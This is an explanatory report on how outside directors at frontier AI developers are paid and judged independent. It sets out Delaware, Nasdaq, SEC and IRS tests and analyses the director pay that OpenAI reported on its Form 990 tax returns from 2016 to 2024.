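# Board pay and director independence at frontier AI developers

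## What outside directors do and how their pay becomes public

Frontier AI developers build the most capable artificial intelligence models. The main American-owned ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each answers to a board of directors, its own or a parent company's, and every one of these boards includes outside directors, also called non-employee directors, who are there to check management. They can help dismiss a chief executive, reject a spending plan or, at some developers, hold back a model that looks unsafe. Companies usually pay them, often partly in shares. How much of that pay is public depends on the developer's legal form.

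### The work of a board

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the management, or the direction, of its board. At a large company the board directs the business but does not run it day to day. Anthropic's account of its own governance describes the usual arrangement, in which the board picks and oversees the leadership team, above all the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else. A single director cannot give orders alone, because under Delaware's default rules the board acts by majority vote of the directors present, as long as enough of them attend. Directors are also fiduciaries, which a business-law course from Lumen Learning defines as people "to whom power is entrusted for another's benefit".

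Executives can sit on boards too, and nearly every chief executive does. But an executive on the board supervises their own work, and one who reports to the chief executive also votes on their own boss. A director who earns a living elsewhere can vote against the chief executive without risking their livelihood. In July 2026, for example, the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY.

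This freedom comes with distance from the company's daily work. Outside directors have other jobs, meet only from time to time, and get most of their information about the company from the managers they oversee. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, so a director can meet every legal duty and still not learn what management left out.

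Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees, usually for audit, pay and nominating new directors. Delaware law lets a committee use most of the board's powers. AI developers have added committees for safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model release or require changes to it. In October 2026, the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

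Whoever elects directors can generally remove them as well. Delaware's default rule lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director with or without cause. Where a company's charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only that class can remove those directors without cause. This matters a lot at AI developers because several have unusual classes of shares. A director who wants to stay on the board has to keep the confidence of whoever holds the votes for that seat, who may be the person the director is supposed to check.

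### What directors receive

An outside director's pay usually has three parts. The retainer is a fixed yearly cash fee for serving on the board. Directors who chair the board or one of its committees receive extra fees, and ordinary committee members often do too. The equity award is shares, or rights to shares that vest over time, so its value follows the share price.

Director pay varies fairly little among large listed companies. Tonello's *Board of Director Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* reports 2025 medians for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, of $105,000 for the cash retainer, $190,000 for stock awards and roughly $325,000 for total pay. Committee chairs received an average of $26,236 more, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation Snapshot* (2025). Spencer Stuart also found that the share of these companies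 paying fees for attending board meetings fell from 21% in 2015 to 2% in 2025. Tonello points out that a flat retainer avoids the suspicion that directors call extra meetings for the money.

Shares are the largest part of directors' pay, and the part people argue about. They make up 59% of the average package, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025). The standard argument for them is that a director who owns shares gains and loses with the shareholders. The asset manager BlackRock wants director pay to align their interests in this way and prefers long-term equity, Tonello reports. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, accepts equity awards of a fixed value but discourages awards that depend on the company's performance, because they may compromise a director's independence.

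The alignment argument is further complicated at OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic because both are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's account of its governance lists share-based pay, elections and lawsuits among the ordinary mechanisms that push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. It also raises concerns about externalities, or costs to people who have no contract with the company.

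If a board delays a profitable model over a safety concern and the delay lowers the share price, directors who hold equity lose money. They would also lose money if a disaster hurt the company, so equity gives them some reason to be careful. But it gives them no financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for, which directors of a PBC are supposed to weigh. A cash retainer doesn't change with the share price, though a director may still want to keep receiving it.

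### Who sets the pay

Directors normally set their own pay. The Delaware Code gives the board authority to do so unless the company's charter or bylaws restrict it. A compensation committee usually proposes the figures and the full board approves them, often after a consultant has compared the company with others of similar size in similar industries.

Surveys of this kind help to explain why pay is so uniform, because a board that pays close to the median can easily defend its figure. *Director Compensation Is Up, But Not For Leadership Roles*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, summarises a survey by the consultancy CAP that put median pay for an ordinary board member at $342,000, up from $335,000 a year earlier. About a third of the companies had disclosed a raise, nearly always at least partly in equity. The comparison depends on which organisations count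 as similar, though. An AI developer with a charitable parent could plausibly compare itself with technology companies, biotechnology firms or large foundations, and get quite different answers.

About three-quarters of the companies in Tonello's data have a shareholder-approved limit on directors' yearly pay. The median limit is $750,000, more than double what a typical S&P 500 director receives, so a typical cap restricts only unusually high pay. Companies also like caps because they lower the risk of a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, over directors approving their own pay.

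These safeguards are weaker at a controlled company, a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Stock exchange rules exempt such a company from some independence requirements, including the one for an independent compensation committee. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors before its listing that it would use the exemption. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026) reported that only SpaceX's audit committee would have to consist entirely of independent directors. CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, discussed the independence of SpaceX's board and committees in a letter to the company and objected that its supervoting shares have no expiry date. A shareholder vote on a pay cap is also a weaker check at a controlled company, since the controlling holder can decide the result alone. A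 nonprofit has no shareholders to hold such a vote, so the limits on its directors' pay come from tax and charity law.

### Three disclosure regimes

A nonprofit reports its directors' pay on Form 990, the yearly return that most American tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and that the public can read. The form lists every director, paid or not, and what the nonprofit paid each one. A separate column shows pay from related organisations, meaning entities under common control with the nonprofit, such as a for-profit arm. With extensions, a nonprofit can file its return for a calendar year as late as November of the following year.

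A listed company reports directors' pay in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting. Tonello explains that Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a table of every element of pay: cash retainers, committee chair fees, equity awards and any perquisites, with footnotes on how the company valued them. The table shows an equity award's value on the day it was granted, and that figure does not change even if the shares later triple. The list of directors' shareholdings in the same document shows what a director now has at stake. A company about to list for the first time gives similar information in a registration statement, usually on Form S-1.

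A private company does not have to publish what it pays its directors. It may tell its investors, and a court or regulator may compel it to hand over the figures, but no routine filing makes them public. Anthropic and xAI were in this position for years.

### Where each developer stood in December 2026

OpenAI falls under two regimes. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, since a reorganisation in October 2025 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC and can replace any of them at any time. The Foundation has no shareholders, and a nonprofit board of this kind normally fills its own seats. The Foundation files a Form 990, while OpenAI Group, as a private company, publishes no pay table.

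Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also serve on the Group board. The exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and that committee in 2026. Both attend Group board meetings only as non-voting observers. For directors on both boards, the related-organisation column of the Foundation's return is the main routine place where pay from the for-profit side could become public.

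That would change if OpenAI listed its shares. It confidentially submitted paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), so any details in the draft about directors' pay remain private. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026. By December, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

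Anthropic, a Delaware PBC, has just gone public, pricing its shares on 18 November for trading on the Nasdaq exchange from the following day (Anthropic, 2026). According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the directors. For the remaining seats, a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes, and the public's shares carry the other 49.9%. Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that they will generally be unable to affect the election of directors, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Trust is designed so that its trustees have no financial stake in their decisions, but the directors they elect may have one, depending on how Anthropic pays them.

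The other three developers report through listed companies that also have large businesses outside AI. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose shareholders elect its board. One class of Alphabet shares, held mostly by the founders, carries extra votes. Meta's shareholders also elect its board, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than half of the votes.

xAI merged into SpaceX, a merger that The Next Web (2026) described ahead of SpaceX's listing in June 2026. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement, Elon Musk's shares are enough to elect the entire board. They also protect Musk's own seat, because only the class of shares that Musk controls can vote to remove him, as Fortune (2026) reported. At all three parents, the published figures show what a director earns for overseeing the whole group, advertising or rockets included. They give no separate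 price for overseeing AI.

Pay tables also don't capture every tie between a director and management. Days after its IPO, SpaceX named Roelof Botha to its board and audit committee as an independent director, meaning one whom a given rulebook treats as free of compromising ties. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia's Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026), Botha was PayPal's finance chief when Musk ran it, and has worked since 2003 at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that backed SpaceX. A history like that might make a director deferential, or it might give one the standing to tell Musk something unwelcome, and the independent label doesn't show which. For Botha and every other outside director at these companies, the evidence has to show whether their pay and other ties leave them free to say no to management.

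## Legal tests of independence and limits on directors' pay

In the United States, stock exchanges, the SEC, the IRS and Delaware's courts each define an independent director differently, so the same person can pass one test and fail another. Most of these definitions use bright-line tests, which automatically disqualify a director once a tie or a payment exceeds a stated limit. Delaware's judges look at the whole relationship, though a 2025 statute now connects their inquiry to the exchanges' rules. None of the definitions sets a dollar limit on what a company may pay a director for board service.

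### Nasdaq's rule

Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta all trade on Nasdaq, which generally requires a majority of independent directors on the board. Under Nasdaq Rule 5605(a)(2), a director is not independent if the board thinks a relationship would interfere with their judgement. The rule also lists ties that prevent a director from counting as independent, whatever the board thinks. These include having worked for the company in the past three years, or having a close relative who was one of its executive officers in that time. With a few exceptions, a director is also not independent if they or a family member accepted more than $120,000 from the company in any 12-month period within the past three years.

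Fees for serving on the board and its committees don't count towards Nasdaq's $120,000 limit, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains. An equity award for board service doesn't count either, even if it is worth millions. Nasdaq raised the limit from $100,000 in 2008, and the SEC received no comments on the proposal (SEC, 2008). The limit has not changed since, although consumer prices have risen by about half.

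A separate limit covers the company's dealings with any organisation where the director is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer. The director does not count as independent if payments in either direction exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's gross revenue for the year, whichever is more. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) uses $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* The percentages allow larger payments between larger companies.

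Even if a director has none of the disqualifying relationships on the list, the board must still make its own finding of independence. It needs a record showing that it considered the relevant relationships and how much they matter, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Nasdaq Director Independence Standards Rule 5605* (2026). A director's own colleagues, usually including the chief executive, therefore judge whether that director is independent. For compensation committee members, the board must also consider the sources of their pay, which Gibson Dunn notes include ordinary board fees.

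### The exemption for controlled companies

Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from many of its independence rules. Most of a controlled company's directors can be non-independent, and executives or the controlling shareholder can sit on the committees that set pay and choose nominees. The company still needs an independent audit committee, and its independent directors must meet without management. The exemption is optional, and a company that uses it must tell investors.

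The usual justification is that a majority owner can protect their own investment without independent directors. That makes sense for a parent company overseeing hired managers, but less so when the owner is also the chief executive, as at Meta and SpaceX.

Under the Delaware Code, someone with a third of the votes can count as a controlling stockholder if they also manage the business and have as much power as a majority holder. A Delaware court could therefore find that a founder with less than half the votes controls a company, even though the company does not qualify for Nasdaq's exemption.

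### The stricter rule for audit committees

The SEC sets a tougher independence test for members of the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts and outside auditor. The current text of Rule 10A-3, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, bars them from accepting "any consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company beyond their pay as directors. According to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*, the SEC expressly refused to exempt small sums, so even a $500 consulting fee would disqualify a member.

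The ban also covers indirect payments, including fees to an audit committee member's spouse or minor child. Fees to a firm where the member is a partner or executive officer count too, if the firm provides the company with accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services. The chief executive of a bank that helps a developer sell its shares therefore can't sit on that developer's audit committee, however small the bank's fee.

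Audit committee members also can't be affiliates, meaning people who control the company or are under common control with it. Someone who owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares, and is not an executive officer, does not count as controlling the company. Owning more than 10% creates no presumption that they do or don't control it.

An exception covers people who sit on the boards of both a listed company and its affiliate, as long as they earn only ordinary board pay from each. This would matter for people on both OpenAI boards if OpenAI Group listed. Newly listed companies can comply in stages, with one independent audit committee member at first, a majority after 90 days and a fully independent committee after a year.

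### The tax return's definition

A nonprofit reports on Form 990 how many of its voting directors are independent. It has to use the form's definition for this and can't substitute its own, as the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* explains. The IRS instructions set four conditions, which a director must meet throughout the tax year:

- The director was not paid as an officer or employee of the nonprofit or a related organisation.
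- The director did not earn more than $10,000 from them as an independent contractor, leaving aside reasonable pay for serving on the board.
- Neither the director nor a family member was involved in a transaction that the nonprofit must report on Schedule L, the part of the return that covers dealings with insiders.
- Neither was involved in a similar transaction with a related organisation.

The IRS gives examples of how these conditions apply. A director who receives reasonable board pay plus $7,500 for other work is still independent. A school's board chair who is also paid to run staff meetings and evaluate teachers is not independent, because that is an employee's work. A director who also sits on the board of a related organisation, and whose child earns $40,000 from that organisation, isn't independent either. Donors can be independent however much they give.

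The instructions exclude reasonable pay for serving on the nonprofit's own board, but in OpenAI's case they leave unclear whether fees for serving on a related company's board are also excluded. The form requires only the number of independent directors, so a reader can't tell from that line which directors the nonprofit counted. The nonprofit can rely on questionnaires that the directors fill in themselves. A low count is embarrassing but not illegal, because federal tax law generally doesn't require any particular number of independent directors.

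### How Delaware's courts judge personal ties

Delaware judges have traditionally asked whether a particular director could be impartial about a particular decision. The best-known example is *In re Oracle*, a 2003 ruling by the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. Shareholders had accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares on inside information. Oracle asked two newer directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims, and the two recommended dropping the claims.

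Neither professor depended on the accused directors for a living, but one of the accused was a Stanford colleague who had taught one of the professors. Another was an alumnus whose family foundation had given the university millions of dollars. Ellison had also supported research there and had discussed giving far more. The judge, Leo Strine, let the case continue. He reasoned that people care about more than money, and that these ties could affect someone asked to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of serious wrongdoing.

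The professors lost partly because they had to prove their own independence. Usually the burden of proof is on the shareholder. Before suing on a company's behalf, a shareholder must ask the board to bring the claim, unless at least half the directors couldn't consider the request impartially. A shareholder who skips this step has to give detailed reasons to doubt the directors' impartiality, without yet having the right to question them under oath. In a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's company, Delaware's Supreme Court held that moving in the same social circles was not enough reason to doubt a director's independence.

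In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge a director's independence by passing a statute known as SB 21. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, courts must now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director isn't a party. A shareholder can rebut this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction, or a material relationship with someone who does. An interest or relationship is "material" if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Being nominated or elected by someone with a material interest in the transaction is not, on its own, evidence that the director isn't disinterested.

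SB 21 also made the label more useful to companies. Approval by an informed committee of disinterested directors now protects most deals with a controlling shareholder from damages claims. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to use such a committee, a vote of the disinterested shareholders, or both. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the court's decision of 27 February 2026 also upheld the statute's retroactive application.

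The first ruling on the presumption followed in June. In *Ayers v. Foley*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) considered a $50 million share grant from Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, to its founder and chairman, William Foley. A shareholder argued that several directors were too close to Foley to judge a claim over the grant. Three sat on boards of other companies linked to Foley and held small stakes alongside him in the business that owns the Vegas Golden Knights, an ice hockey team. Two had also invested with him in European football clubs.

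The court found that these facts did not rebut the presumption, and it dismissed the claims over the grant. Vice Chancellor Will read "substantial" to mean that the facts must be important, so a long list of trivial ties can't rebut the presumption. The complaint did not show that Foley had power over the directors through these investments, or could deprive them of money that mattered to them.

It is unclear how *Oracle* would be decided now. The professors there had the burden of proof, and *Ayers* concerned an earlier stage of a lawsuit. But *Ayers* also held that the presumption applies beyond the transactions that SB 21 protects, and that reasoning could extend to a committee like Oracle's. If it does, a board's finding of independence under Nasdaq's rule would weigh against the kind of tie that Strine thought important.

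The presumption covers only listed companies. Anthropic's directors could benefit from it when the company went public, while OpenAI Group's directors can't unless their company lists. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law applies to its directors.

### Owning shares in a public benefit corporation

Under a 2020 amendment to Section 365 of Delaware's corporation code, directors of a public benefit corporation who own shares in it do not have a conflict of interest for that reason alone when they balance shareholders' interests against other people's. The exception is a shareholding that would create a conflict at an ordinary company.

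This rule is generous, because a PBC director is supposed to balance competing interests fairly, and owning shares gives the director a financial reason to favour shareholders. At an ordinary company, that incentive is consistent with the director's main duty. Suppose a director holds $10 million in an AI developer's shares and votes to release a profitable model despite a safety concern. The shareholding alone would not count as a conflict, so a court would probably defer to the decision if the director was properly informed and a sensible person could have made the same choice.

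People harmed by a PBC's conduct can't sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Only shareholders can, and at a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Those shareholders have their own financial interest, which may not favour more caution.

### Why directors' pay counts as self-dealing

Courts usually defer to a board's business decisions, but not when directors set their own pay, because they benefit from the decision. If a shareholder challenges the pay with enough supporting facts, the directors must show that both the amount and the way they set it were entirely fair to the company. They can avoid this burden if disinterested shareholders approve the pay in an informed vote.

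The leading case is *Investors Bancorp*, which Delaware's Supreme Court decided in 2017. Shareholders of a New Jersey bank had approved a plan that limited the total equity its outside directors could receive. The board then used its discretion to give those directors awards averaging more than $2 million each. The court held that approving a plan's general limits does not count as approving the awards made under it. For that, shareholders have to approve the specific awards or a formula that leaves the directors no discretion.

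A shareholder can challenge an award even if it falls below the company's pay cap. Besides a cap, the law firm Haynes Boone (2026) recommends good records and pay that reflects the company's overall performance.

Tesla's directors agreed in 2023 to return about $735 million in cash, shares and stock options to settle a suit over the pay they had awarded themselves from 2017 to 2020. They also gave up their pay for 2021 to 2023, and admitted no wrongdoing. Stock options made up much of the sum because Tesla's share price had risen so far after the company granted them.

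Shareholders can also bring challenges over much smaller amounts. In *Ayers*, the shareholder challenged the outside directors' own pay as well as Foley's grant. Between 2022 and 2024, Fidelity's compensation committee had raised their annual retainer from $80,000 to $120,000 and their annual equity award from about $248,000 to $280,000. It also gave each of them a one-off award of $100,000. Without the one-off award, each director's package came to about $400,000, somewhat above the S&P 500 median of roughly $325,000.

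The shareholder's claim over the Fidelity directors' pay survived. The directors could not rely on SB 21's presumption because they were parties to their own pay awards. The shareholder had alleged that Fidelity's results were mediocre compared with its peers', and the company's strong score on a profit measure chosen by its own committee was not enough to defeat the claim at that stage. The committee members who approved the pay must defend the claim that they breached their duties, and the directors who only received it may still have to give some back. The court has not decided whether the pay was unfair.

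The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders who could sue over directors' pay. Federal tax law bars a charity from paying its insiders more than a reasonable amount, and the IRS can tax any excess. State attorneys general can also act against a charity that wastes its money. A charity gets some protection if people without a conflict of interest approve the pay in advance, using data on comparable organisations, and record their reasons. A board can't easily meet the first condition when it votes on a fee that every member will receive.

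### One director under every test

Suppose the chief executive of a large bank joins the board of an AI developer and receives $140,000 a year in board fees. The bank spends $100 million a year on the developer's models, and the developer's revenue is $40 billion. Assume for the tax test that the developer belongs to a nonprofit, and for the other tests that its shares trade on Nasdaq. The last column shows the results if the $140,000 is for consulting instead.

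| Test | $140,000 in board fees | $140,000 in consulting fees |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq: pay | Passes, because board fees don't count | Fails, because the limit is $120,000 |
| Nasdaq: business dealings | Passes, because the limit is $2 billion | Passes for the same reason |
| SEC: audit committee | Passes | Fails, because any consulting fee disqualifies |
| Form 990 | Probably passes, if the board pay is reasonable | Fails, because the limit is $10,000 |
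| Delaware: presumption under SB 21 | Applies to most decisions, if the board finds the director independent | Does not apply, so a court would weigh the facts |

The bank's chief executive would easily pass Nasdaq's business dealings test. The developer is the recipient, and 5% of its revenue is $2 billion, twenty times what the bank spends. The NYSE's limit is 2% of the bank's revenue, so the same $100 million would exceed it if the bank's revenue were below $5 billion.

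For the audit committee, it matters which company pays the other. The bank is buying from the developer, so the developer isn't paying the bank's chief executive through the bank. If the developer hired the bank to arrange a share sale, the chief executive would have to leave the audit committee, though they might still be independent under Nasdaq's general rule.

The Form 990 result depends on who owns the bank. Under the IRS's draft *Instructions for Schedule L (Form 990)* (2025), a company connected to a director counts as an insider if it is a "35% controlled entity", and the head of a large bank is unlikely to own that much of it. But in one of the IRS's examples, a law firm employee raises no problem on the assumption that they are not an officer of the firm. A chief executive is an officer, so a cautious nonprofit might not count this director as independent.

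Under Delaware law, whether a director counts as disinterested depends on the decision. If the board votes on whether to dismiss the developer's chief executive, the banker is presumed disinterested. If it votes on the bank's own contract, the banker works for the other party and shouldn't count as disinterested. If the banker receives $140,000 in consulting fees, the presumption no longer applies, but a Delaware judge wouldn't automatically treat the banker as biased. The judge would ask whether that sum matters to someone with a bank chief executive's income, and it probably doesn't.

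### Ties the tests miss

None of the bright-line tests covers friendship. Nasdaq leaves it to the board's judgment, and in Delaware an ordinary friendship isn't enough to show that a director lacks independence, even without SB 21. Nasdaq's list also omits past working relationships at other companies, so Roelof Botha can count as independent at SpaceX even though he worked for Musk at PayPal.

Directors can also pass Nasdaq's independence tests despite large investments. Owning the company's shares does not disqualify them, whatever the shares are worth. A director could hold $1 billion of shares in a chipmaker that supplies the developer and pass the business dealings test, as long as they neither controlled nor ran the chipmaker. A Delaware court could still find that the director had a conflict in a vote on buying those chips, but someone would first have to sue and show the conflict.

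The exchange and tax tests cover payments already made, not business that a director's company hopes to win. The chief executive of a bank that wants to manage a developer's share sale next year may be reluctant to annoy the developer's management, but would still pass the tests as one of its directors. Delaware's definition of a material interest does include a "potential benefit", but an outsider would struggle to prove what the bank was hoping for.

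The fixed dollar limits in the bright-line tests also apply regardless of a director's wealth. Board fees of $140,000 could double an academic's income but matter little to the head of a large bank. Delaware's courts can consider this difference, but the shareholder has to supply the facts. In *Ayers*, the shareholder added up ten years of fees that two directors had earned on boards linked to Foley, but the argument failed because the complaint didn't show that the money mattered to them.

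## What OpenAI's tax returns show

Most of OpenAI's outside directors worked unpaid until the end of 2023. In 2024, eight of them received about $971,000 between them, and OpenAI's for-profit side paid all of it. These figures come from the Form 990s that the nonprofit has filed for every year since 2016.

An officer must sign each Form 990 (*Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*) under penalty of perjury. Altman, the chief executive, signed OpenAI's returns for 2023 and 2024. He therefore vouched for figures on the pay and independence of the people who oversee him, although the board's audit committee approved both returns first.

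### Nine years of directors' pay

The *Openai Inc* page in ProPublica's database of nonprofits lists each person's pay for every year from 2016 to 2024. Its figures match the original returns for 2020, 2023 and 2024. The table below counts people as outside directors if they had no other job title at OpenAI. That includes Altman in 2016 and 2017, because he is first listed as president in 2018.

| Year | Outside directors with pay | Outside directors without pay | Total |
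|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None | Altman, Musk | $0 |
| 2017 | None | Altman, Karnofsky, Musk | $0 |
| 2018 | None | D'Angelo, Karnofsky, McCauley, Musk, Yoon | $0 |
| 2019 | None | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Yoon | $0 |
| 2020 | Zilis $200,000 | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley | $200,000 |
| 2021 | Zilis $100,000; Hurd $67,433 | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Toner | $167,433 |
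| 2022 | Zilis $75,000; Hurd $75,000 | D'Angelo, Hoffman, McCauley, Toner | $150,000 |
| 2023 | None | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Summers, Taylor, Toner, Zilis | $0 |
| 2024 | Summers $143,702; D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann and Taylor $140,000 each; Seligman and Simo $127,500 each; Nakasone $99,030; Kolter $53,494 | None | $971,226 |

OpenAI could have afforded to pay its board in the early years. In 2016 it paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, $1.9 million, while Altman and Elon Musk received nothing. But unpaid boards are normal at American charities, and several of OpenAI's directors were already very rich.

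Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd were the only outside directors paid before 2024. Zilis worked at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and Hurd is a former congressman from Texas. Their pay in 2021 and 2022 came from related organisations, so OpenAI's for-profit side was paying some directors three years before it paid the whole board.

In 2022 Zilis and Hurd each received $75,000, while four other outside directors received nothing. The $75,000 looks like a standard yearly fee, which the other four may have declined or never been offered. Form 990 doesn't require an explanation of why some directors receive more than others, and OpenAI didn't give one.

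### Zilis's $200,000

Zilis's payment in 2020 stands out because the nonprofit made it directly, and it was more than the nonprofit itself paid any member of staff that year. The expense statement in OpenAI's 2020 return lists $250,000 for officers and directors, which equals Zilis's $200,000 plus $50,000 for Chris Clark, the chief operating officer.

OpenAI reported the whole sum as base pay and listed Zilis only as a director. It also reported that Zilis worked ten hours a week, compared with three for every other outside director. Over a full year, the pay comes to about $385 an hour.

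The longer hours suggest that Zilis did something beyond ordinary board work, but OpenAI did not say what the payment was for. Schedule J, which breaks down higher earners' pay, gives only the amount. In Schedule O, where nonprofits add explanations, OpenAI wrote that a committee of disinterested directors had set the pay of its chief executive and other officers using data on comparable organisations. It did not mention directors' fees. The return has no Schedule L because OpenAI answered "no" to every question about dealings with insiders.

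OpenAI reported that four of its eight directors in 2020 were independent. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, all worked there, so one of the five outside directors must also have failed the form's independence test. If that was Zilis, OpenAI presumably regarded some of the $200,000 as payment for other work, since reasonable board pay doesn't disqualify a director.

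However, OpenAI didn't have to name the directors it counted as independent, and Holden Karnofsky is another who may not have qualified. His wife, Daniela Amodei, worked for OpenAI in 2020, and a relative's job can make a director non-independent under the form's rules.

OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022 reports that six of its nine directors were independent. Three of the nine worked at OpenAI, so the six must be the outside directors, including Zilis and Hurd. OpenAI therefore seems to have treated their $75,000 payments as ordinary board fees. The filing doesn't show what the 2020 payment was for, because Karnofsky had left the board by 2022.

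### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's return for 2023 lists no pay for any outside director. It also gives the dates when directors joined and left, which show who was on the board when it dismissed Altman that November. Reid Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left by the end of May. The remaining outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who served alongside Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

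D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever voted to remove Altman. The first three were outside directors who had never received a fee from OpenAI, so they had no board income to lose. Sutskever had income at stake because the for-profit side paid him $300,000 that year.

One decision by a very small group is too little evidence to show that unpaid directors are bolder, and these directors had many other reasons to act or hold back. D'Angelo, for example, was a successful technology founder who would hardly have noticed a fee the size of Hurd's.

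The zero for Hurd is a little odd, because Hurd served for five months of 2023 and would have earned about $31,000 at the previous year's rate. If OpenAI had paid the money late, Hurd should appear on the 2024 return, which must list any former director who received more than $10,000 in that role. Hurd isn't listed, so OpenAI had probably stopped paying directors by the start of 2023.

### What eight directors received in 2024

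By the end of 2023 the board had three members: D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Taylor and Summers had joined on 29 November as part of the deal that brought Altman back. D'Angelo is the only outside director who served both before and after Altman's dismissal. After six years without pay, he received $140,000 in 2024.

On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo were joining its board. Paul Nakasone followed on 13 June and Zico Kolter on 8 August. Dividing each director's pay by the fraction of the year they served gives a rough yearly rate.

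| Director | Pay reported for 2024 | Served from | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers | $143,702 | Start of year | $144,000 |
| D'Angelo | $140,000 | Start of year | $140,000 |
| Taylor | $140,000 | Start of year | $140,000 |
| Desmond-Hellmann | $140,000 | 8 March | $171,000 |
| Seligman | $127,500 | 8 March | $156,000 |
| Simo | $127,500 | 8 March | $156,000 |
| Nakasone | $99,030 | 13 June | $179,000 |
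| Kolter | $53,494 | 8 August | $134,000 |

At these rates, a full year of fees for all eight would cost about $1.2 million. Some directors probably earned extra for committee work, as they would at a listed company. That could explain why Desmond-Hellmann received $12,500 more than Seligman and Simo, who joined on the same day. But Form 990 combines retainers and committee fees into one figure, so this is a guess.

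The yearly rates are also correct only if fees built up evenly from the day each director joined. But Desmond-Hellmann received exactly as much as D'Angelo and Taylor, who served all year. This may be because OpenAI started paying everyone in March, in which case the true yearly rate for D'Angelo and Taylor was also about $171,000.

Both rates are well above the median cash retainer at S&P 500 companies, which is $105,000 excluding committee fees. They are far below the median total pay of roughly $325,000, most of which comes in shares.

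OpenAI reported that each outside director worked five hours a week for the nonprofit in 2024, and none for related organisations. That is 260 hours over 52 weeks, so a director who earned $140,000 received about $538 an hour.

The reported hours don't look carefully measured, though. OpenAI gave the same number for all eight directors, whatever committees they sat on. For 2023 it reported three hours a week for every outside director, including those who dismissed Altman as chief executive and then negotiated the terms of his return. If the directors worked ten hours a week in 2024, those paid $140,000 earned about $269 an hour.

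Altman's salary was much lower than the directors' full-year fees. In 2024, Altman received $65,638 in salary and $48,036 in other compensation, a category that covers benefits. A director on $140,000 that year earned more than twice Altman's salary for a reported five hours a week, while Altman reportedly worked forty. Altman received no pay from 2016 to 2018, $24,143 in 2019, and between $55,000 and $65,000 a year from 2020 to 2023. These salaries are weak evidence of Altman's incentives, because founders who run technology companies rarely depend on their salaries.

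### Who paid the directors

Every dollar that the eight outside directors received in 2024 came from related organisations. In other words, the business they oversaw was paying them.

There was a practical reason for the nonprofit not to pay the directors itself. Its 2024 revenue was $691,271, less than their combined fees. It had $14.7 million in assets at the end of the year, so it could have paid them for a while, but that would have left less for grants.

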